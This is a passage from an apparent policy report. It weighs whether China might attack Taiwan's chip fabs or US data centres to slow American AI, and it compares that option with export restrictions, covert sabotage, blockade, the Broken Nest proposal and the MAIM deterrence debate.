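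Other statements point to retaliation and to coercion, which is threatening further harm to change an opponent's behaviour. Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the Revolutionary Guard linked one strike on Bahrain to the assassination of Iranians and threatened to punish technology companies "much more severely" if the killings continued. According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Guard presented the July strike as revenge for American attacks on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin.

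We therefore class the strikes mainly as retaliation and coercion, with perhaps some wartime denial. They weren't preventive attacks on future American AI, since a few data centres in the Gulf could hold only a small part of American compute. The timing is even stronger evidence, because the United States had kept Iran under a broad trade embargo since 1995, but Iran attacked American data centres only after the United States bombed it.

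The strikes are also weak evidence about what would deter China, because Iran was already under attack and had less to lose by adding another target, whereas China would be starting a war. They are better evidence about what happens once a war begins. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan for other reasons, the fabs and data centres on both sides would probably be targets too.

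Amazon's customers could recover by moving to data centres in other countries. American chip designers have no comparable reserve of fabs, so a strike on Taiwan would do far more lasting harm than the destruction of a few buildings in the Gulf.

### From the cases to a base rate

None of the four cases in our comparison class includes a denial attack. The embargoes add up to about 73 years, most of them in the Soviet case. If the risk of a denial attack had been 4% each year, the chance of seeing none would have been about 5%, compared with 48% if the risk had been 1%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a risk much above 4% a year, but it is too short to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

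A common rule of thumb for events that have never happened is to add half an event to the count. That gives a base rate (the frequency in comparable situations) of about 0.7% a year. Mistakenly counting Japan's seizure of oil as a denial attack would triple the rate to 2.1%.

Even the lower figure depends heavily on the rule, and it rests on the assumption that every year is equally dangerous. A year without a strike in the 1970s is poor evidence about a year in which China's leaders might believe that AI was about to decide the balance of power. The Cold War cases also lacked a target like Taiwan, where so much of a rival's supply is in one place, within easy range and outside the rival's own territory. Both differences would raise the estimate for a future crisis.

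Other differences would lower it. Japan is the only clear case in which an embargo led to war. Unlike China, it had no nuclear weapons to protect it from a stronger rival, was losing the fuel it needed to fight, and could hope to capture a replacement.

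## Comparing attack with the other ways to deny chips

By late November 1941, Japan's leaders thought war was the only way left to get oil. China, by contrast, has many options short of war. It has already cut off supplies that American factories need, and has won concessions by promising to restore them. An attack on Taiwan's fabs would therefore have to be better for China than the best of these options, not just better than doing nothing.

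The test from our discussion of games shows how much harder an attack is to justify when China has a quieter option. In that game, China lost 29 from an attack under export controls and 100 from lasting American dominance, so an attack had to cut the chance of dominance by more than 0.29. Suppose China loses only 5 from a quieter measure that cuts that chance by 0.10, for a net gain of 5. An attack must now cut the chance by more than 0.34 to be the better choice. If the quieter measure stops working, the threshold falls back to 0.29.

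The ratings in this table are our judgements.

| Option | Cost to China | Damage to the United States | Reversible? | Deniable? | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting materials | Low at first, higher as buyers find other suppliers | High prices, some halted factories, no known loss of AI chips | Yes | No | Very low |
| Withholding ordinary chips | Low to moderate | Car plants stop within weeks, AI hardly affected | Yes | No | Very low |
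| Buying up supplies | High, but China can use what it buys | Small while Washington controls the sales | Yes | Partly, as ordinary trade | Almost none |
| Covert or cyber sabotage | Low unless exposed | Probably days to months of delay | No, but repairable | Often | Low to moderate |
| Quarantine of Taiwan | Moderate to high | From late deliveries to a complete stop | Yes | No, but China could call it law enforcement | Substantial |
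| Blockade of Taiwan | High | Complete stop while it lasts | Yes, until fighting starts | No | High |
| Missile attack on the fabs | Very high | Two to three years of delay | No | No | Very high |

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China began with gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, which is used in fibre optics and infrared sensors. From August 2023 it required licences to export these two minor metals. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and some very hard industrial materials.

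The restrictions on rare earths did more damage. These 17 metals are used in strong magnets, among other things, and China made 94% of the world's sintered permanent magnets in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for seven of the heavier rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply, and carmakers in America and Europe struggled to find magnets. GlobalCapital's *China turns critical minerals into a battleground as US panic-buys* reports that Ford had to halt production at one plant.

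In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They covered foreign products containing as little as 0.1% Chinese material, according to Benchmark's *China tightens rare earths export controls ahead of US trade talks*. They also treated advanced chips separately, with the Chinese commerce ministry deciding case by case whether to allow the supply of rare earths for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, advanced memory, or the machines that produce them. This gave Beijing a legal way to obstruct the same industry that a missile attack would hit.

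China suspended the October rules before most of them took effect. The table shows where its main restrictions stood in early December 2026.

| Restriction | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
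| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
| Broader rare earth rules, including those on advanced chips | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The January dates come from Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a Chinese state media report, and AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Both extensions last two months, while the original suspensions lasted a year.

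### Effects on prices and factories

The suspensions brought American buyers little relief, because the April 2025 licence requirements stayed in force. From November 2025 to September 2026, China sent the United States an average of 19.3 tonnes a month of the restricted rare earth compounds and metals, down from 76.8 tonnes before the requirements, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Shipments recovered briefly in March 2026 but fell to zero in May, the month Trump visited Beijing, as Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) shows.

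Yttrium is the rare earth to watch in chip supply chains. Fabs etch patterns into wafers with plasma, which also wears away the inside of the etching machine. Particles from worn parts can ruin chips, so manufacturers protect the parts with coatings of yttrium compounds. By mid-November 2026, high-purity yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and $9 in China.

Japan, which makes many of the materials and machines that other countries' fabs use, has lost even more of its supply. China restricted exports to Japan in January 2026, during a dispute over the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan. In the first nine months of the year, China sent Japan 18 tonnes of yttrium oxide, compared with 887 a year earlier, according to *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha. Japan bought more elsewhere, but its total yttrium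 oxide imports still fell by about 70%.

So far the yttrium shortage has hurt small suppliers more than chipmakers. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in February that two North American coating companies had to pause production, and that one turned away smaller customers to save material for makers of jet engines. Chip production had not suffered by then, and in November the Japanese memory maker Kioxia also reported no effect. Stockpiles probably explain much of this. A fab also needs so little yttrium that it can afford almost any price, so the danger is that it can't find any to buy.

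Scandium, used in components for 5G phones, could run short sooner. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that American stocks of it would last months rather than years. A US official suspected that China was targeting chip companies, because China asks licence applicants to name the final user. But 5G components aren't AI processors, and we have found no evidence that any of these restrictions has reduced the supply of AI chips.

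The restrictions can also hurt China. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that turns Chinese yttrium into coating material, opened a sales office in Shenyang in April to sell the material to China's chip equipment industry. By August it had no yttrium to spare for its Chinese customers.

### What China obtained in return

China's restrictions have worked better as a bargaining tool than as a way to deny chips. In the summer of 2025, Washington lifted a short-lived ban on selling chip design software to China and agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets". After the October rules, the United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods. It also suspended for a year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

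China's leverage has won it some chips but has not stopped Washington from restricting others. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thinks China has gained from the American stance on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, but this overstates the gain on technology.

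Even so, these gains suggest that an attack is less likely. A government that uses magnets to get more chips is trying to end its dependence on American permission, or at least to get that permission on better terms. It also needs to hold something back to offer later, and a missile attack would leave it with nothing to offer. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted by AsiaOne, says that China has learned to keep its promises "step by step".

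The restrictions also serve purposes unrelated to AI. A Royal United Services Institute paper by Sanderson (2026) finds that China's rare earth strategy focuses on supporting its own manufacturers and their exports. A Chinese factory that pays $9 for something that costs an American factory $1,650 has an obvious advantage. Some of what looks like pressure on Washington may therefore be industrial policy that Beijing would want anyway.

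### How long the leverage will last

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned in 2025 that China might lose economic leverage and could then consider more drastic steps. There is some evidence that its leverage is diminishing. Enlit cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that the leading supplier's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. The Pentagon guarantees the American producer MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main product for ten years, so cheap Chinese exports can't easily bankrupt the company.

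The heavier rare earths will take longer. The consultancy CRU estimates that China still has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate them. An American company delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026, but the Australian producer Lynas doesn't plan to make yttrium until 2028, as 王 reports. China could also slow its competitors by selling more. S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026) warns that easier Chinese exports could threaten billions of dollars of American government investment in new suppliers.

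China's leverage over heavy rare earths will probably remain strong through 2027 and begin to weaken around 2028. American dependence on Taiwan should also start to fall then, as the second Arizona fab and its packaging plants come into use. An attack would therefore lose value to China at about the same time as restricting rare earths, its best alternative, which makes it less likely that fading leverage alone would push Beijing into attacking.

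### Nexperia and the draft AI export controls

A dispute over Nexperia showed how quickly a shortage of simple chips can stop factories. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes cheap components for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power over its major decisions because it feared the chief executive was moving technology and production to China. Four days later, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of its products. By the end of October, Honda had halted a plant in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America.

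China began to exempt civilian buyers in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November, so the pressure had worked within seven weeks. But Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese plant, so each half of the company was short of something that the other made. China could use this kind of pressure again, especially as foreign customers move more orders for ordinary chips to SMIC, but it would hurt carmakers far more than AI companies.

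The draft AI controls that China published on 16 October 2026 would deny even less. They cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They would restrict the deployment of certain Chinese models abroad, but foreigners could still use those models through websites and apps. Technology that is already public is exempt. American laboratories have better models and don't buy computing clusters from China, so the draft wouldn't slow American AI much, though it might protect Chinese technology or give China something to bargain with.

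### Buying what the rival needs

During the Second World War, the Allies tried to deny Germany tungsten by buying it first, a tactic called preclusive buying. Germany needed tungsten for cutting tools and armour-piercing shells, and after it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 it relied heavily on ore from neutral Portugal and Spain. British and American agencies bought as much of the ore as they could, including ore they didn't need.

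Buying tungsten to keep it from Germany was expensive for the Allies. The price in Portugal rose from about $1,100 a ton in August 1940 to around $20,000 in October 1941. High prices also encouraged more people to dig for tungsten, which added to the amount the Allies had to buy. Germany still got a good deal of it. Shipments to Germany fell sharply only in 1944, after the United States had cut off Spain's oil. Spain agreed in May to limit its tungsten exports to Germany to a small monthly quota, and Portugal stopped its exports in June.

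China can't easily copy this, because American controls stop it from bidding for the best chips. It could do so on a small scale by buying chips that Washington allows, such as the H200. Each H200 it bought would add to its own supply and use scarce high-bandwidth memory that might otherwise have gone into a chip for an American data centre.

Beijing has left its H200s in Hong Kong, although taking them could have slowed American AI and strengthened China's. That suggests China's leaders don't much value denying the US chips for its own sake.

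### Covert sabotage and Stuxnet

Unlike export restrictions, sabotage gives a state a chance to harm a rival without admitting it. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that was built to damage uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it.

David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Estimates of the delay vary widely. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that the evidence of any serious effect was circumstantial. Iran's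 enrichment capacity had grown over the same period, and discovering the worm had made Iran more careful about protecting its plants.

Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran's enrichment program might have grown faster without the worm. But if the officials were right, Stuxnet delayed Iran almost as long as we expect the destruction of TSMC's fabs to delay the United States, at far lower cost and without starting a war.

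That result would be harder to get at TSMC than at Natanz, a single plant with unreliable machines whose original designers Iran couldn't ask for help. TSMC has many fabs, expert suppliers and a strong incentive to restart quickly. In August 2018 a computer virus that entered by accident stopped production at several of its fabs, and the company restored all the affected equipment in about three days. A deliberate attack could do much more damage, but saboteurs who wanted to stay hidden would have to limit it, because they might pass off a few days of lost production as an accident but not a two-year stoppage.

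We therefore expect covert sabotage to cause repeated small delays. Chinese saboteurs could target AI laboratories as well as chips, and a setback to the leading laboratory might matter more than the loss of a week's chip output in Taiwan.

### Quarantine and blockade

China could also isolate Taiwan without damaging a fab. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan* (Bonny Lin and colleagues, CSIS, 2024) distinguishes a quarantine, in which coast guards and other law enforcement agencies control traffic, from a blockade, which is a military operation. In a quarantine, China might require ships to undergo Chinese customs inspections before reaching Taiwan. A blockade is an act of war under international law, but China would present a quarantine as a domestic matter.

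Restricting Taiwan's air or sea traffic could reduce the supply of chips by stopping exports or, more slowly, by cutting off energy imports. Finished AI chips are light and valuable, so they mostly leave Taiwan by air. Controls on air freight would stop them, but inspections of cargo ships wouldn't. Taiwan also imports about 96% of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and all of that gas comes by ship.

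Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham (2025) ran 26 wargames of such a campaign for *Lights Out? Wargaming a Chinese Blockade of Taiwan*. Without new deliveries, Taiwan's gas ran out in about ten days, and its coal and oil lasted weeks or months longer. In the worst cases, Taiwan had only enough power for essential services, and manufacturing stopped. Convoys could bring in enough to sustain the island, but often with heavy losses of ships and crews. Some games ended in a deal, while others escalated to missile strikes on bases in Japan and Guam and on the Chinese mainland. The researchers concluded that a blockade wasn't an easy or safe option for China.

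Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, imagine a quieter campaign in which China announces military exercises and inspections around Taiwan but promises TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe. Nervous insurers drive most other traffic away. As the island runs short of food and fuel, Chinese state companies offer to buy 51% of TSMC, and the pressure will end if Taiwan accepts. Washington would find it hard to fire the first shot. China's aim in this scenario is control of TSMC, which it would lose by destroying the fabs. Collins and Erickson consider the scenario unlikely and think TSMC's employees might refuse to work for Chinese owners.

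A blockade would delay American AI for only about as long as it lasted, so China would have to maintain it for two or three years to match the effect of destroying the fabs. By Bloomberg's estimates, even the first year would reduce China's output by more than half as much as a war would. Taiwan would probably give in, or the United States would try to break the blockade, long before the delay grew that long.

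A quarantine that stopped only AI chips bound for America would have fewer drawbacks for China, because Taiwan would still get its food and fuel. China could also offer to resume the shipments in return for better chips. But the quarantine's purpose would be obvious to everyone, and Washington could respond by cutting off the machines and parts SMIC depends on.

### Replacements for an attack, or steps towards one

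Restrictions on materials are mostly a substitute for an attack. They do China little harm, have won it concessions and can be tightened or relaxed as talks proceed. They also depend on trade that an attack would end. Covert sabotage is also a substitute, as long as it stays covert.

A blockade is more likely to lead to an attack. The prospect of sanctions, lost trade and war with the United States does much to deter China from striking the fabs. Once a blockade had brought sanctions and the first casualties, China would already have suffered some of these losses, so a strike would add less to them than it would in peacetime. If American convoys then began to break through, Chinese commanders would also have to choose between giving up and escalating. Beijing would probably have started such a blockade over Taiwan's political status, but it would still put the fabs in more danger.

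China could also try to catch up without denying chips to the United States. CSIS's paper on the race to AGI, written from the viewpoint of a Chinese planner, recommends pooling computing power, hiding progress, and looking for algorithms and chip designs that need less advanced machines. None of its four main elements involves cutting off America's chip supply. Progress on any of them would give China a reason to wait, while failure would make denial more tempting.

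The difference between coercion and denial should help outsiders tell whether the alternatives to attack are running out. A government that wants concessions states its demands and restores supply when they are met. If China began to enforce the October 2025 rules against advanced chipmakers and asked for nothing in return, it would be trying to slow its rival down. This would be even more worrying if Washington had already offered China better chips.

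Other signs would be less clear on their own. China might stockpile foreign spare parts for its fabs, practise controlling air freight from Taiwan, or finally let the H200s in because it had decided every chip mattered. Each has an innocent explanation. China already has reason to stockpile parts, for example, because Congress is considering a ban on servicing its chipmaking machines. Several of these signs together would be much harder to explain away if they appeared after talks had failed and Chinese chipmaking had stalled.

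The situation in December 2026 is different. China has suspended its broadest restrictions, Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce runs until 10 January. If the truce lapses, China's most likely next move is to bring back the October rules and ask for concessions in exchange for suspending them again.

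## Weighing retaliation and threats to destroy the factories first

China could restrict gallium and rare earths because nobody goes to war over export restrictions, but a missile strike on Taiwan could start one. In our test of whether an attack would be worthwhile, we set the expected harm to China from retaliation at an illustrative 25, on a scale where the harm from lasting American dominance is 100. Export controls changed the total harm to China by just 6, so an error in our guess about retaliation could easily matter more than the lost trade that Thompson worries about.

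### What China would put at risk

The United States or Taiwan could retaliate by striking SMIC's fabs. This would add to China's losses and also reduce what it gained from its attack, because China would be less able to use the delay to catch up. In our contest model, a China that doubles its compute every year and doesn't attack has a 6% chance of winning a race decided at the end of 2029. Suppose China attacks, and the retaliation freezes its compute at the 5 million H100 equivalents it has at the end of 2026. Its chance is still 6% if Arizona takes over American production, and 10% if the United States restores nothing, so starting a war would gain China at most four percentage points.

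Cutting off SMIC's supply of foreign machines and parts would have a similar effect, but more slowly. Both replies are credible because stopping SMIC would protect what remained of the American lead, which would give a president a reason to act even after TSMC's fabs were gone. Other threats of punishment, by contrast, often lack credibility because carrying them out only brings the punisher further losses.

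China would also risk its trade. In the US Army War College podcast *Broken Nest*, Cliff (2022) put China's exports to the United States and Japan at more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy. He thought it highly unlikely that either country would keep trading with China in a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg's estimate of a 16.7% fall in China's output covers much more than exports.

The greatest risk for China is war with the United States, a nuclear power. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, and its response to a strike on only the fabs is hard to predict. American forces couldn't restore the fabs, so a president might see little reason to fight. But missiles hitting Taiwan would look like the start of an invasion, and American commanders would have to act before they knew whether a landing was coming. The attack could also kill thousands of people, because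 fabs run day and night.

The table gives a rough estimate based on these possibilities. The costs and chances are our guesses, and the three right-hand columns show how the result changes with what Beijing expects.

| American reply | Cost to China | Beijing expects restraint | Middle estimate | Beijing expects war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and an end to chipmaking supplies | 10 | 60% | 35% | 15% |
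| The same, plus strikes on Chinese fabs and a quick ceasefire | 25 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Long conventional war | 50 | 9.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Nuclear war | 500 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| **Expected cost of retaliation** | | 21 | 38 | 59 |
| **Smallest *r* that justifies an attack** | | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

As before, *r* is how much the attack reduces the chance of a decisive American lead, and the last row includes a loss of 4 for the Taiwanese chips China still buys. The required *r* varies by 0.38 across the columns, whereas export controls changed it by 0.06. Beijing's guess about the American reply therefore matters about six times as much as the trade the controls have removed.

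In the middle column, *r* has to reach 0.42, compared with 0.29 under our earlier assumption. The highest *r* in our contest model was also about 0.42, which assumed the United States restored none of its supply in three years. Nuclear war accounts for 10 of the 38 points even though we give it only a 2% chance. A leader who was sure that any war would stay conventional would need an *r* of only about a third. The table also leaves out how retaliation in kind would change *r*, so it makes attacking look better than it is.

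### Broken Nest

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan deter China by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. This well-known plan doesn't depend on American forces.

McKinney and Harris started from the view that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. That sounds very optimistic for a landing across a hundred miles of sea, but they were right that China would doubt an American threat to fight if it expected to win. They wanted a punishment that would work even if the invasion succeeded.

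Wrecking Taiwan's economy would also hurt China. TSMC was China's most important chip supplier, and Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips that China used in 2020. If TSMC stopped production, China's technology companies would run short of chips in the middle of a war, and the damage would last for years. McKinney and Harris thought this would threaten the Communist Party, whose legitimacy rests partly on economic growth.

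The obvious weakness of the threat is that Taiwan might not destroy its factories, because its people would still need to earn a living after losing the war. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested an automatic mechanism that would start once an invasion was confirmed. The United States and its allies would plan to evacuate TSMC's engineers. Taiwan would also prepare to hit Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai, and to fight a guerrilla war. Washington would organise sanctions and might signal that it would let Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. It would also reassure Beijing that it did not plan to support Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris expected these threats to work only in combination.

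"Broken Nest" cites Sweden as a precedent. During the Second World War, Sweden threatened to destroy its iron ore mines if Germany invaded, and Germany never did. But Sweden also sold Germany ore for most of the war, so Germany had a supply to lose. China also had a supply of chips to lose when the article came out in November 2021, but eleven months later the United States began cutting it off from the most advanced ones.

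McKinney and Harris returned to the subject in 2024 with *Deterrence Gap*, a monograph arguing that deterrents lose their force over time and that Taiwan needs several that reinforce one another. The threat to destroy TSMC seems to us a good example of a deterrent that has weakened, because each new export control and each new Chinese fab reduces what China would lose.

### American statements and Beijing's answer

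The idea moved from a military journal into politics in 2023. Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in the first Trump administration, said that the United States and its allies would never let the factories fall into Chinese hands. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, wrote on social media that disabling or destroying TSMC was "table stakes" if China was taking over Taiwan.

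According to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, O'Brien compared this to Britain's attack on the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany in 1940. It was an unfortunate comparison to offer the Taiwanese, because the British killed almost 1,300 sailors who had been their allies a few weeks earlier. The French later sank much of their remaining fleet themselves when German troops reached Toulon, which is closer to what McKinney and Harris had in mind.

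Beijing was already using the idea to criticise Washington when O'Brien spoke. In February 2023 Chinese state media began discussing the Biden administration's alleged "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase in early March. Later, when Taiwan's president gave O'Brien an award, a Chinese spokesperson accused her party of "selling Taiwan away". Taiwan's government also disliked the idea, and in May its defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces wouldn't tolerate anyone bombing Taiwanese facilities.

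CFR argues that talk of destroying Taiwan's chip factories makes Taiwanese people less willing to resist, because it suggests that Washington sees them as pawns. It also considers the threat unnecessary, since China couldn't run captured fabs without American support. It adds that the threat wouldn't restrain Beijing, whose claim to Taiwan would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian.

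Eric Chan of the US Air Force made a related objection, summarised by Cliff, that a war over Taiwan would damage China's economy so much that losing some chip factories would hardly add to the harm. Cliff agreed, and added that the value of unification is almost entirely symbolic. China already trades freely with Taiwan, and whoever brought the island under Beijing's rule could expect to go down as a national hero. An outsider can't calculate how much a Chinese leader would sacrifice for that.

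Even so, Cliff thought the proposal should be taken seriously, because anything that increased what China would lose by using force could only help to deter it. That is true if China sees the destruction of the fabs as a loss.

### Why the threat can't stop a denial attack

A threat to destroy TSMC's fabs won't deter a state that wants them gone. On our scale, China would lose 4 points from losing Taiwanese chips under export controls. If the loss of the fabs also cut the chance of a decisive American lead by 0.12, China would gain 12 points, so it would be 8 points better off if Taiwan carried out its threat.

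In these terms, the threat deters China only if *r* is below 0.04. With open trade, losing the chips would harm China by 10, and the threat would deter it up to an *r* of 0.10. Export controls have therefore made Broken Nest more likely to backfire. The threat could even make an invasion more attractive, because a Chinese leader who wanted Taiwan and also feared American AI would expect the defenders to destroy the factories that supply it with chips.

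A mechanism that destroyed the fabs automatically would be especially dangerous. It is meant to remove any doubt that Taiwan would act, but it would also let China get the fabs destroyed without firing at them. A convincing fake invasion might be enough to trigger it, and Beijing could then blame Taipei. A blockade or a large exercise could also trigger it by accident.

The lesser-known half of the proposal, a threat to strike SMIC in Shanghai with Taiwanese missiles, holds up better. Chan objects that the loss of Chinese fabs would be minor compared with China's other losses in a war. That makes sense if China invades Taiwan for political reasons. The objection is much weaker against a denial attack, because China would launch one only to improve its position in compute, and losing SMIC would undermine that. However, missile strikes on Shanghai would also make a larger war more likely.

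### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

While Broken Nest was designed to prevent an invasion, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could threaten its rivals' survival, and that losing control of superintelligence would threaten everyone.

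MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which states deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would instead attack because of what its rival was about to build. In this report's terms, such an attack is preventive, and the threat of it is mostly deterrence by denial, since it makes the rival's bid for dominance unlikely to succeed.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

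1. spying on rival AI projects
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres, which they think probably wouldn't be necessary
5. wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

Chip plants appear on the second step, among several things saboteurs might interfere with. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, discusses them a little more. It describes the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that "powerful states could block them for months or years".

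But a missile attack on TSMC fits this scheme badly. The main trigger that Hendrycks and his colleagues propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A laboratory that reached this point would already have its chips, so destroying the fabs would do little in the first months. Data centres would be the natural target. To slow American AI by attacking TSMC, China would have to act years earlier, when it would have much weaker evidence that it needed to.

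MAIM therefore gives China a reason to leave the fabs alone. If its leaders believe they could disrupt an American project at the last moment, they can wait and see whether one ever appears. But the value of this option depends on their ability to use it. Most American AI data centres are on American soil, where a physical attack would be even more dangerous than one on Taiwan, so China would have to rely on spies and hackers. If American laboratories became very hard to penetrate, attacking the fabs would look more tempting. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protecting AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

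They also predict that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they no longer had any hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its best models. China has one of the world's two strongest AI industries, so it is further from that point than Russia.

### Unclear thresholds and false alarms

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) offered early criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and doubted that it would deter. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue.

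Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leading state, the project costs 10, and rivals would stop it 80% of the time. Going ahead is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 10, or 10, which is better than giving up. Rivals would have to stop the project more than 90% of the time to deter the leading state, unless they also threatened to do further harm.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the leading state carries on, because that state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also doubt that any state would press on against such resistance. The point about spending is reasonable, but the one about intentions is less reassuring, because a rival that became certain the leading state was hostile would have more reason to attack.

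Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM has no comparably clear red line. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) finds that MAIM fails some of the established conditions for successful deterrence. He also thinks an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond.

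Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed. A recursion would be harder to notice because it would happen inside a company's computers, and the company might move gradually from using AI as an assistant to letting it run the research.

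AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this difficulty its main objection. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is close to superintelligence. Spies would detect this 90% of the time, but they would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when the rival was not close. By our calculation, only about a third of their alarms would be real. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually be responding to a false one, but if it waited for confirmation, it might act too late. Rehman and his colleagues also warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence.

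Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence for this and think MAIM would help by giving states agreed steps to take before any violence, along with inspections and continuing talks about what each side would tolerate. This is a fair defence of the full proposal, but a weaker one of the minimal version, in which states simply threaten each other. The inspections would also require the kind of cooperation that China and the United States have found difficult.

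In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that relying on threats of sabotage would also require security at AI laboratories to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to see what was going on and interfere. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high, the same rating they give an American race for dominance.

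Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more convincing as a forecast of spying and hacking than as a plan for peace, and even the forecast depends on what China's leaders believe. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney puts about 70% on his first premise, that China will recognise the danger of a decisive American advantage. He expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves but thinks the Beijing establishment may still find such predictions too speculative. Even if China saw the danger, it would still have to choose sabotage, and a form as extreme as bombing Taiwan, neither of which the 70% covers.

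### American plans for a Chinese breakthrough

The United States, like China, might strike to stop a rival's AI. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes considers what Washington should do if China is about to develop AGI first. Among other things, he recommends an exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" and preparations to copy or steal the technology.

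Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's more alarming passages. Stokes writes that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also writes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But he describes bombing as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He asks the government to study such a strike but does not recommend one.

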